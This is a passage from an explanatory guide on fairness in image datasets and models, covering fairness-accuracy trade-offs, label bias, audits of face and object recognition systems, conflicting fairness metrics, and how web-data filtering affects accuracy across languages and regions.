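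In a hypothetical test set with 1,000 pictures each of groups A and B, 500 people from A and 400 from B are smiling. A perfect smile detector labels 50% of A and 40% of B as smiling. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal, so the detector would have to mislabel at least 100 of the 2,000 pictures, for example by labeling 100 unsmiling people in B as smiling. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to at most 95%. Equality of opportunity requires only that the detector find the same share of actual smiles in each group. It already finds all of them, so its accuracy can stay at 100%.

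A looser version of parity can also be met without reducing accuracy. Under a US hiring guideline, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's, and rates of 40% and 50% meet that threshold exactly. Raising the requirement to 90% would force 50 errors and lower accuracy by 2.5 points.

Menon and Williamson call the full curve of these costs the fairness frontier:

cost of fairness level t = lowest error with fairness of at least t − lowest error with no requirement

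A fairness requirement doesn't reduce accuracy until it exceeds the level of fairness that the most accurate classifier already reaches. Beyond that level, the loss can only rise as the requirement gets stricter. When fairness is measured as a difference in rates, each equal increase in fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. The size of the loss depends on how closely the predicted trait follows group membership. If smiling were equally common in two groups, for example, a perfect smile detector would satisfy parity without losing accuracy.

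Changing the least certain answers adds the fewest errors. *The cost of fairness in classification*, a fuller 2017 version of the paper, shows that the best constrained classifier shifts its cut-off for each picture according to how likely the picture is to show a member of the group in question. Changing a correct and certain "no" to "yes" adds one error. If a picture has a 45% chance of showing a smile, the same change raises the chance of error only from 45% to 55%, so a hundred such changes would add about ten errors instead of a hundred.

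Menon and Williamson stress that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is inherent in the problem, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it. They assume in their proof that the images are fixed and the labels are correct, but a dataset builder can change both the images and the labels.

The same reasoning applies when the requirement is a small accuracy gap between groups. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that fairness and accuracy must conflict if the most accurate model has unequal errors and nothing can improve results for the worst-off group, because the gap can then be closed only by making results worse for better-off groups. The paper also cites research in which collecting more data, or correcting for bias in existing data, improved both fairness and accuracy.

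### When the test labels are biased

The counts for the 2,000 smile pictures could also result from annotation errors. If 500 people in each group were smiling but the annotators missed 100 of the smiles in group B, the dataset would still record 500 smiles for A and 400 for B.

| | Model that copies the annotators | Model that finds every smile |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers for group A | 500 | 500 |
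| "Yes" answers for group B | 400 | 500 |
| Accuracy on the annotators' labels | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on correct labels | 95% | 100% |

A researcher who tests both models on the annotators' labels will conclude that parity costs five points. In fact it gains five.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this argument with simulations, since researchers rarely know the correct labels for real data. They generated some datasets from scratch and adapted another from US criminal records, then corrupted the labels by varying amounts to the disadvantage of one group. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate when scored on the corrupted labels, which is the familiar trade-off, but they were more accurate when scored on the original labels, and this advantage grew as the corruption increased.

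This result depends on an assumption that Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal", which means that the correct labels are independent of group membership. Menon and Williamson find no conflict between fairness and accuracy under the same assumption. Wick and colleagues consider it reasonable in many situations, such as judging whether people are qualified for a job. When they used criminal records that did not satisfy it, enforcing parity reduced accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only when the bias was large.

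The two histories of the smile pictures produce exactly the same labels, so a builder cannot work out from the labels alone which one is true. Somebody has to look at the pictures again, preferably with different annotators. Even careful relabelling would not correct for how the pictures were chosen. People in both groups might smile equally often in life, but if the dataset has family snapshots of one group and passport photographs of the other, accurate labels would still give the misleading impression that the first group smiles more.

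Wick and colleagues also simulated this kind of problem, by making positive examples of one group scarcer in the training data. Ordinary models became unfair to that group. Two standard fairness methods, which took their statistics from the skewed training data, overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which also used unlabelled examples from the whole population, stayed close to parity and was more accurate than the ordinary model. This gives dataset builders a reason to keep a broad collection of unlabelled images, though none of these experiments used images. The NeurIPS (2019) reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but remained dissatisfied with its experiments, according to the published review.

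The problem can remain even when the labels are accurate, because the images can be worse for one group. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta, Wei and colleagues assume that the labels are right but that positive and negative cases are harder to tell apart in the disadvantaged group. Their numerical example uses exam scores, but a camera that underexposes darker skin could have the same effect on a face detector.

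In the privileged group, scores for negative cases centre on 0 and scores for positive cases on 4. In the disadvantaged group, they centre on 1 and 4. All the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and positive and negative cases are equally common. The best cut-off for each group is therefore halfway between its two centres. This is 2 for the privileged group, with an error rate of 2.3%, and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, with an error rate of 6.7%.

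Now suppose a rule requires the model to miss positive cases equally often in both groups. There are two simple ways to comply:

- Raise the privileged group's cut-off to 2.5. Its error rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, and the disadvantaged group gains nothing.
- Lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2. It now has fewer missed cases but many more false alarms, and its error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

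The second option seems to reduce accuracy for the people the rule is supposed to help. But a cut-off of 2 would be both fair and the most accurate if negative cases in the disadvantaged group also centred on 0, as they might with better measurements. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" data always exists, and they argue that researchers should measure accuracy against it.

The proof gives this only limited support, because it shows that it is always possible to describe data on which a fair classifier is also the most accurate, but not that the description matches the world. Dutta and colleagues accept that the ideal data is not unique and suggest choosing a version close to the existing data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, a 2025 paper with a similar aim, uses a causal model to adjust existing data towards an imagined fairer world. Both approaches require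 someone to decide what a fair world would look like before calculating anything.

Dutta and colleagues' other suggestion, recording an additional feature, is easier to act on. They prove that this makes the cases easier to separate if, and only if, the new feature carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second, much weaker score lowers the disadvantaged group's error from 6.7% to about 5.7%. Better lighting or a second photograph might similarly reduce a face detector's errors, but a brightened copy of the old photograph would not, in principle, because it contains no new information.

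Recent work suggests that dataset builders should worry about biased labels at least as much as about how many examples each group has. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels damaged fairness considerably more than having too few examples did. Even when labels were only weakly biased against a disadvantaged group, leaving that group out of the training data could give fairer results than including it. Adding pictures of a small group, as the budget formula recommends, may therefore reduce fairness if the people labelling them do not understand what they show.

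Biased labels do not always produce a visible accuracy gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects. When a model can tell two groups apart, badly drawn labels for one group mostly reduce accuracy for that group. When it cannot, the errors can spread to both groups and look like a general loss of quality. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that the labels are fair.

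### Finding the source of a gap

A builder who discovers an accuracy gap has to decide what to fix. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, divides each group's error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information, for instance because the pictures are too blurred. Bias has a narrow technical meaning here: the error that a type of model makes systematically, whichever training sample it learns from. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of one particular training sample. (When answers are simply right or wrong, the variance part needs a correction, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck.)

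The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these parts. In an invented case, group A has an error of 8% and group B an error of 20%. This gap has two possible explanations.

| | Group A | Group B, too few images | Group B, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Variance | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| Total error | 8% | 20% | 20% |

More images reduce variance. If group B has too few images, collecting an unlimited number for both groups would shrink the gap between them from 12 points to 2. If group B's images are poor, collecting more would still leave a gap of 10 points, and the builder should spend the money on better cameras or additional information. A large difference in bias would require a different model that is flexible enough to fit both groups.

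When the data is noisier for some groups than for others, a model can have equal errors across groups only if it gets more information or performs worse than it could for at least one group. Many methods of enforcing fairness worsen performance in this way. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in settings such as medicine, and recommend investing in data first.

Builders can estimate part of this by training models on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. The curves usually follow a power law, like the one in the budget example, and level off at an error that more data cannot reduce. When models predicted income from census records, the difference between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggested that a difference of about four points would remain with unlimited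 data. For book reviews, Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely.

Small groups do not always have the highest error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, rather than for white patients, who made up 70.8%. A dataset builder who assumed that the smallest group needed the most help would have spent money badly.

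Separating noise from bias is harder, because both contribute to the floor of the curve. With data as complex as images, nobody can estimate noise reliably without further assumptions. A partial solution is to train two types of model on the same images. Noise does not depend on the model, so if one model has a much smaller gap, the difference cannot be due to noise. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies the same three-part division to image classifiers.

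The method also assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues do not study historical bias in labels. If annotators consistently miss the same kind of smile in group B, a model can learn to make the same mistake, and noise, bias and variance will all look low.

### Consent, categories and the choice of task

The formulas above, like an accuracy score, do not account for consent, but a builder can use them to estimate how much asking for it would increase error. If half the people in each group refused, an error of 10/√n would rise by 41%, and the lowest average error in the budget example would rise from 12.3% to 17.4%. The formulas cannot determine whether the higher accuracy would justify not asking.

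Collecting extra data from a minority can make its treatment worse. Rolf and colleagues warn that this may burden people with surveillance or bypass their consent. Dutta and colleagues reply that job applicants and patients in pain usually want to provide more information, and that institutions can request it from everyone. That is a fair answer for hiring and medicine, but it does not apply to people whose photographs a dataset builder has scraped without their knowledge.

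Builders also choose the dataset's categories before any of the mathematics applies. If a label is insulting, the sensible remedy is to delete it, which reallocating images or moving a cut-off cannot do.

Rolf and colleagues explicitly assume a well-specified task and a performance measure that is meaningful for all groups. Some tasks do not meet that standard. Even if a model said to recognise criminals by their faces were equally accurate for every ethnic group in its test set, people would still have good reasons not to build it.

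## Tests of models on different groups of people and places

Most of the accuracy gaps described so far came from invented examples or from models that researchers trained themselves. Measuring the gap in a finished product is simpler because the auditor does not need to know how it was built. The auditor collects test images, labels each with the right answer and the group it shows, runs the model on them, and compares its accuracy across groups.

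A test set can be balanced by group or only labelled by group. Balancing makes the scores of small groups more certain because it gives those groups more images. Going from 50 images to 250, for example, cuts the margin of error on a score of 80% from about 11 percentage points to 5. The mix can differ from the real population without harm as long as the auditor reports each group separately.

The group labels also need to be right. Auditors of face software typically use other software to guess each person's demographic group. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that unreliable guesses distort the result. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for group A and 75% for group B, the groups are equally large, and the software mislabels a random tenth of each group as the other. The auditor will measure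 93% and 77%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. It first checked the skin types in two existing test sets. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

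They then built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They picked three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because many of the members there are women and because the two groups of populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Parliamentarians are also public figures, and their governments publish the portraits under licences that allow reuse.

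Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which has six skin types. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. They then merged types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because a label judged from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They based gender labels on names, titles and appearance, and used only two because the products they tested recognised only two.

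The audit took place in April and May 2017. The last row of the table gives each product's calculated overall error on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, assuming its error rate for each group stayed the same.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
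| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with IJB-A's mix | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. With the older benchmark's mix of people, every product's overall error rate would have been less than half as high, and a buyer would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Testing by gender alone or by skin type alone would also have understated the problem. Face++, for instance, made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

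The European portraits were sharper than most of the African ones, so poor image quality might have caused the products' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and high-resolution. All of Microsoft's errors there were still on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. However, the South African sample has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so zero errors on them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%.

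The portraits were an easy test because people faced the camera in steady light, so the products would probably have done worse on everyday photographs. All of these scores are for 2017 software, which the companies replaced soon afterwards.

### Whether publishing the scores changed the products

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) studied what happened after the first audit named the three companies. According to a summary of the results, all three released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. These women make up 21.3% of the benchmark, so that improvement alone would cut the overall error by 3.8 to 6.5 points. The updates made the products both fairer and more accurate, at least on this benchmark.

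The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%, against 8.66% and 6.60% overall. Both companies lagged well behind those named in the first audit, but this is limited evidence that publicity made the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017 and it is unknown how much they had improved since. The named companies could also have tuned their products to the benchmark, which was available for download, so a drop in error on the same 1,270 portraits may overstate the improvement for other people.

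### Household objects around the world

Models can also work better in some places than in others. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from many countries, records each household's income. According to *FACET*, by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, researchers use it more than any other dataset to test for gaps in performance by geography and income.

De Vries, Misra and colleagues tested six object recognition systems on the Dollar Street dataset in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for countries such as Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States.

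The researchers examined the mistakes and found that the same kind of object can look different from one home to another. Dish soap, for example, may be a bar or come in a plastic bottle. Objects also appeared in unfamiliar settings, such as toothbrushes outside bathrooms. The researchers suspected that these mistakes arose because dataset builders take images mostly from a few rich regions and search for them in English. A search for an English word tends to return the version of the object that English speakers photograph.

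Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) examined whether better models had closed the accuracy gap between regions. They tested nearly 100 models on Dollar Street and a second collection of photographs of objects from around the world. As models improved on ImageNet, they improved up to 2.5 times as much on the field's usual test sets as on the worldwide photographs. Every model's accuracy differed between regions, by 7 to 20 points, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

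The gap can widen even when accuracy rises in every region, if it rises fastest in the best-served one, so a wider gap does not mean that models with higher average accuracy perform worse in poor countries. It does suggest that builders cannot ignore geography and rely on rising average accuracy to close the gap. Both studies predate today's general-purpose models, so their figures do not measure the current gap.

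### FACET and finer labels

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark contains only portraits, so it suits only one kind of task. Gustafson and colleagues at Meta built FACET to test models that classify images, find people in them or trace those people's outlines. It has 32,000 images of 50,000 people. Annotators sorted the people into 52 categories, such as guitarist, nurse and skateboarder, and labelled 13 attributes, including perceived skin tone, age group, gender presentation, hair type, tattoos and lighting.

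The images come from SA-1B, the Segment Anything dataset. The builders took their candidate categories from WordNet's entries for people, removed offensive ones and kept only those with at least 500 examples in the full ImageNet, so that researchers could test existing models without retraining them. They searched for candidate images by caption rather than with a recognition model, because a model that missed certain people would have excluded them from a test meant to detect such failures.

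FACET treats skin tone with more caution than Gender Shades did. Its builders consider the Fitzpatrick scale unreliable for labelling images and too coarse for dark skin, and use the ten-step Monk scale instead. Three annotators each choose at least two neighbouring tones for every person, and the dataset keeps the whole spread of answers. All the labels record how a person looks to an annotator. (FHIBE, a later consent-based dataset, asks the people themselves.)

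With these labels, an auditor can test whether a model that detects people misses those with dark skin more often, and whether the problem is worse if they also have coily hair. An auditor can also test whether a model recognises a skateboarder less reliably when the skateboarder looks like a woman. The dataset's builders found performance gaps between groups in every kind of model they tested.

Even a dataset of 50,000 people gives small groups when an auditor divides it finely. Splitting each category of about 960 people by three gender presentations, three age groups and ten skin tones would leave an average of about 11 people per combination, and far fewer in the rare ones. Researchers have to choose which combinations matter before they start, or accept very uncertain scores.

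FACET's builders forbid training on its annotations. This keeps the test valid, but the most carefully labelled images can't be used to fix the performance gaps they reveal.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses gender, compares two photographs. It computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

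The US standards institute, NIST, has tested commercial face recognition algorithms for demographic differences on a larger scale than academic auditors can. NIST (2019) ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positives were more common for African American women when algorithms searched a database of 1.6 million US mugshots. Not every algorithm showed this difference, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Accuracy therefore did not require unequal errors in that test, although a developer with more money or better data may do well at both.

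NIST now publishes a continually updated table of results. To measure false matches, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones. Each algorithm's threshold allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, and NIST then computes the false match rate for each combination of two sexes, five age groups and five regions. To measure false non-matches, it uses lower-quality photographs from airport immigration.

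According to NIST, the two errors tend to have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Cameras may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs tall and short people at an angle. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, when an algorithm generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs from one group. Too few images of that group in the training data can cause this. A dataset builder may therefore be able to reduce false matches by collecting more faces from that group, while reducing false non-matches may require better cameras.

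Face recognition has become much more accurate overall since 2019. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, finds that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, but that the software still makes more errors on women than on men and on Black people than on white people. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (September 2026) reported that different algorithms had taken the lead in NIST's latest comparison of photograph pairs, while the differences between groups remained.

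The trend is better for a separate task, estimating a person's age from a photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and demographic differences were falling among the newest algorithms that developers had sent to NIST.

How much a difference in error rates between groups matters depends on the settings used in practice. British police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs with an algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At a lower setting, the software produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 4 false positives if the people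 were white and 550 if they were Black.

The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a bias that matters. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system because a fairer and more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

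Newer uses of face images also show large gaps. In November 2026, *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, from the European research project ALFIE, described an audit of six models that detect drowsiness in drivers, including one of ALFIE's own. Using about 2,000 images, the auditors tested each model on the full camera frame and on the face alone. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of drowsy drivers a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

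The best- and worst-served ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points in every test. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a gap that was not visible in its overall accuracy. The models did significantly better on bearded drivers in 9 of the 12 tests, which suggests that they had learned something about the training pictures unrelated to tiredness.

### Why fairness measures disagree

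When ALFIE's auditors ranked the six models by an averaged fairness score, two scored highest because they were close to guessing, and a model that guesses performs equally badly for every group. The accuracy gap has the same weakness. The usual remedy is to read any fairness score alongside the model's accuracy, but fairness measures can also contradict one another when two systems are about equally accurate.

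NIST publishes several of them side by side. In a hypothetical example, systems X and Y each serve four groups of equal size and make almost the same total number of false matches.

| | System X | System Y | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 in each group | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 4, 4, 4, 20 | |
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 10 | 5 | Y |
| Worst rate ÷ average rate | 1.3 | 2.5 | X |
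| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 | X |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, on a log scale | 0.38 | 0.26 | Y |
| Gini coefficient | 0.58 | 1.00 | X |

The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. NIST's version of the Gini coefficient is the average difference in rates between pairs of groups, divided by the average rate. For all five measures, a lower value means a fairer result.

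X has an unusually low false match rate for one group, while Y has an unusually high rate for one group. The ratio of worst to best therefore makes X look worse, while measures that compare the worst group with an average make Y look worse. X is the better choice for someone worried about the group most exposed to false accusations, because its worst rate is half of Y's. None of these measures includes false non-matches, which could reverse the choice again. A false non-match at a passport gate delays a traveller, whereas a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest.

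This is a practical problem for anyone certifying a product as fair. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures under varied conditions and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias being assessed. Fime, a testing company, carried out the study with academic partners, and Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes it as showing that no single measure is reliable. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the current international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, calls for testers to report both error rates for every group but prescribes no overall score. A vendor who wants a single number can therefore still choose the one that makes its product look best. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, call combining results for many subgroups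 an often overlooked choice.

The choice of threshold can also distort the results, through manipulation or honest mistakes. Suppose the similarity scores between images of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.5 in group B. A threshold of 3 gives false match rates of 0.13% and 0.62%, nearly a fivefold difference. If a tester sets a separate threshold of 3.5 for group B, the measured rates become equal, but the difference will return when the product is used in an airport with one threshold for everyone. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports results with separate thresholds only for comparison with older work and strongly discourages the practice, because it makes systems look fairer than they are.

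Rankings can conflict even when models are judged only on accuracy. In *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), the face matcher FaceNet beats ArcFace on a common measure that summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but ArcFace wins at a strict threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, so buyers should compare products at the threshold they will use.

Some differences in accuracy between groups arise by chance. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) grouped people by the first letter of their names and reported accuracy gaps of about 7 to 17 points. The paper's figures are hard to trust because it reports 5% false positives, 3% false negatives and 90% accuracy for one group, which is arithmetically impossible. Still, using meaningless groups for comparison is a sound idea. An auditor can shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. The drowsiness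 audit did this, and all of its gaps by ethnicity were larger than chance would explain.

### Limits of audits

An audit can show that a gap exists without revealing its cause. The companies in Gender Shades did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data. The previous section's method of separating noise, bias and variance is little help to outsiders, because they cannot retrain a commercial product on larger samples.

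The makeup of a test set also doesn't show whether the training data caused a gap between groups. The drowsiness auditors note that Middle Eastern drivers were among the worst served although they were one of the largest groups tested, and conclude that the cause is not simply too few examples. But a large group in the test set only makes the measured gap more certain, and doesn't show how many Middle Eastern drivers were in the data other people had used to train the models. To find out whether the training images caused a gap, researchers have to change those images and retrain the model while keeping everything else the same.

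Group scores also don't show whether a more accurate system is good for the people it recognises. According to FAS, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. Staff confronted customers because of false matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Equal error rates would not have made this fair, because if 80% of face recognition searches take place in one community, about 80% of the false matches will too.

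FAS also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition, most of them of Black people. Better software might have prevented some of these arrests, but in others the police relied on very poor images or ignored contrary evidence. In one case, they arrested a pregnant woman even though footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Some critics think the attention to error rates is a distraction. Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2022), in *There is an elephant in the room*, argue that biometrics researchers have adopted fairness measures but have not been influenced by the public debate over how governments and companies use the technology on racial minorities. US immigration officers now use face recognition to check people's status. With a more accurate system, they would wrongly detain fewer citizens, but surveillance would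 also become more effective against people who never wanted to be recognised.

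## Experiments on filtering image data from the web

Several teams have trained vision-language models on different sets of images to measure how the choice of data affects accuracy. These models learn to relate images to text by training on pairs of the two. They need so many images that nobody looks at most of them. Developers scrape billions of captioned images from the web and use automatic filters to select the useful ones.

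The experiments show that common filters tend to raise accuracy on ImageNet and lower it on pictures from poorer and non-Western places. But dataset builders can get part of the benefit of worldwide data with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and in one set of experiments, more varied data improved accuracy on both ImageNet and pictures from these places.

### How the filters work

A program goes through archived web pages and copies each picture with its caption, which is often the alt text that a page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. Some captions describe the picture well. Others are file names, slogans or strings of search terms. Builders typically narrow the collection in three steps:

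1. They remove duplicates, unsafe images and oddly shaped pictures such as banner advertisements.
2. They keep only pairs with captions in the languages they want, often just English.
3. They apply a quality filter, which scores how well each caption fits its picture and discards the pairs with low scores.

The scores come from an existing vision-language model, often CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts the picture into a list of numbers, x, and the caption into a list of the same length, y. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

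similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |x| is the length of x drawn as an arrow. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, a photograph of a stove gets (0.6, 0.8), an English caption gets (0.8, 0.6) and a Turkish caption with the same meaning gets (1, 0). The English caption scores 0.96 and the Turkish one 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, the builder would keep the photograph only if it came from the page with the English caption.

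Because CLIP learned from English captions, a CLIP-based quality filter can also act as a language filter, even if nobody intended it to. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) estimates that English captions make up about a third of a random web crawl but most of several popular filtered datasets.

Builders add to the slant when they tune the filter. They try several cut-offs, train a model on each dataset and keep the version with the best benchmark scores, which nearly always include ImageNet accuracy. About 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Great Britain. Adding a well-captioned photograph of a Ghanaian kitchen does little to raise a model's score on those pictures, while adding another photograph of a terrier may help. A builder who values geographic diversity but picks the cut-off by ImageNet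 score will still get data that resembles ImageNet.

### English-only against worldwide data

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, measured the effect of the language filter using three training sets made from WebLI, a large Google collection of web images. The first had only image-caption pairs with English captions. The second had pairs from the whole world in their original languages. The third had the same worldwide images with all captions machine-translated into English, which separates the effect of the images from the effect of the language.

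They trained SigLIP models, a newer relative of CLIP. At each step, the model compares about 16,000 pictures with their 16,000 captions in every combination. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which for each combination is:

penalty = log(1 + exp(z × (b − t × similarity)))

The value of z is 1 if the picture and caption belong together and −1 if they do not. Training also adjusts the numbers t and b. The penalty falls as pictures become more similar to their own captions and less similar to others. If no caption mentions Tehran's Milad Tower, this penalty does little to train the model to distinguish it from other towers.

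Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training, so all used the same amount of computing. The researchers trained three models on each dataset from different random starting points, to see how much results varied by chance. They tested most skills by zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into named categories without training on labelled examples of those categories. The model treats each category name as a caption and picks the one most similar to the image.

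| Accuracy | English only | Worldwide, original languages | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 59.28% | 55.81% | 54.00% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| Dollar Street (household items) | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| GeoDE (objects from six world regions) | 91.82% | 92.00% | 92.84% |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.30% | 69.09% | 69.96% |

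The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet and COCO, and the translated worldwide models scored higher on the other four tests. All these differences were statistically significant. A team that reported only the two best-known benchmarks would have chosen the English filter and missed its worse results on the other four. English-only models labeled the Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

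The income gap on Dollar Street also shrank. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of items in the richest households and 29.9% in the poorest, a difference of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the difference was 27.4 points. The gap narrowed because poorer households gained most. Accuracy rose overall, although it fell somewhat for North America and Europe. The remaining gap is still very large, which suggests that the language filter explains only a modest part of the disparity.

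Results on Dollar Street may also understate the benefit of worldwide data. The researchers used only the 21,536 of its 38,479 photographs whose subjects they could match to ImageNet categories. The test therefore excluded objects that have no ImageNet category, and those may be the objects on which English-only models do worst.

The gains also varied by language. On MaRVL, worldwide data helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili. This may be because removing a filter can only restore pictures that are already on the web.

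Without translation, worldwide data barely beat English-only data on Dollar Street and GeoDE, partly because the category names in the tests were English, which suits a model trained on English text. To set language aside, Pouget and colleagues also tested the part of the model that handles pictures on its own, by fitting a simple classifier that learns from a few examples to guess where a photograph was taken. With up to 25 examples per country, the English-only model located 23.2% of GeoDE photographs correctly, against 37.1% for the untranslated worldwide model and 36.5% for the translated one. The choice of training pictures therefore made a difference regardless of the language of their captions.

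Guessing a photograph's country is a strange measure of fairness, however. It shows that a model has learned what places look like, but a person in Lagos gains more from a model that recognises their stove than from one that identifies its country. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they never define culture and mostly compare countries, regions and incomes instead. These are imperfect substitutes for culture. Two families in one city can share a religion and a cuisine but have very different kitchens because one is richer.

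Choosing test images from many countries does not solve the problem either. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the models on Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 pictures from regions associated with 36 languages, using either English captions or captions translated into English. Most of the pictures from non-Western countries looked like tourists had taken them, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

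### The mix and order of training data

A builder can use both datasets. Pouget and colleagues tried mixing them throughout training, and training on one and finishing with the other, a step called fine-tuning. The English pairs are already part of the worldwide set, so mixing gives them extra weight.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.84% | 70.36% |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.43% | 70.28% |
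| Mixed, equal parts | 48.31% | 69.67% |
| Mixed, one part English to five parts worldwide | 49.68% | 68.92% |
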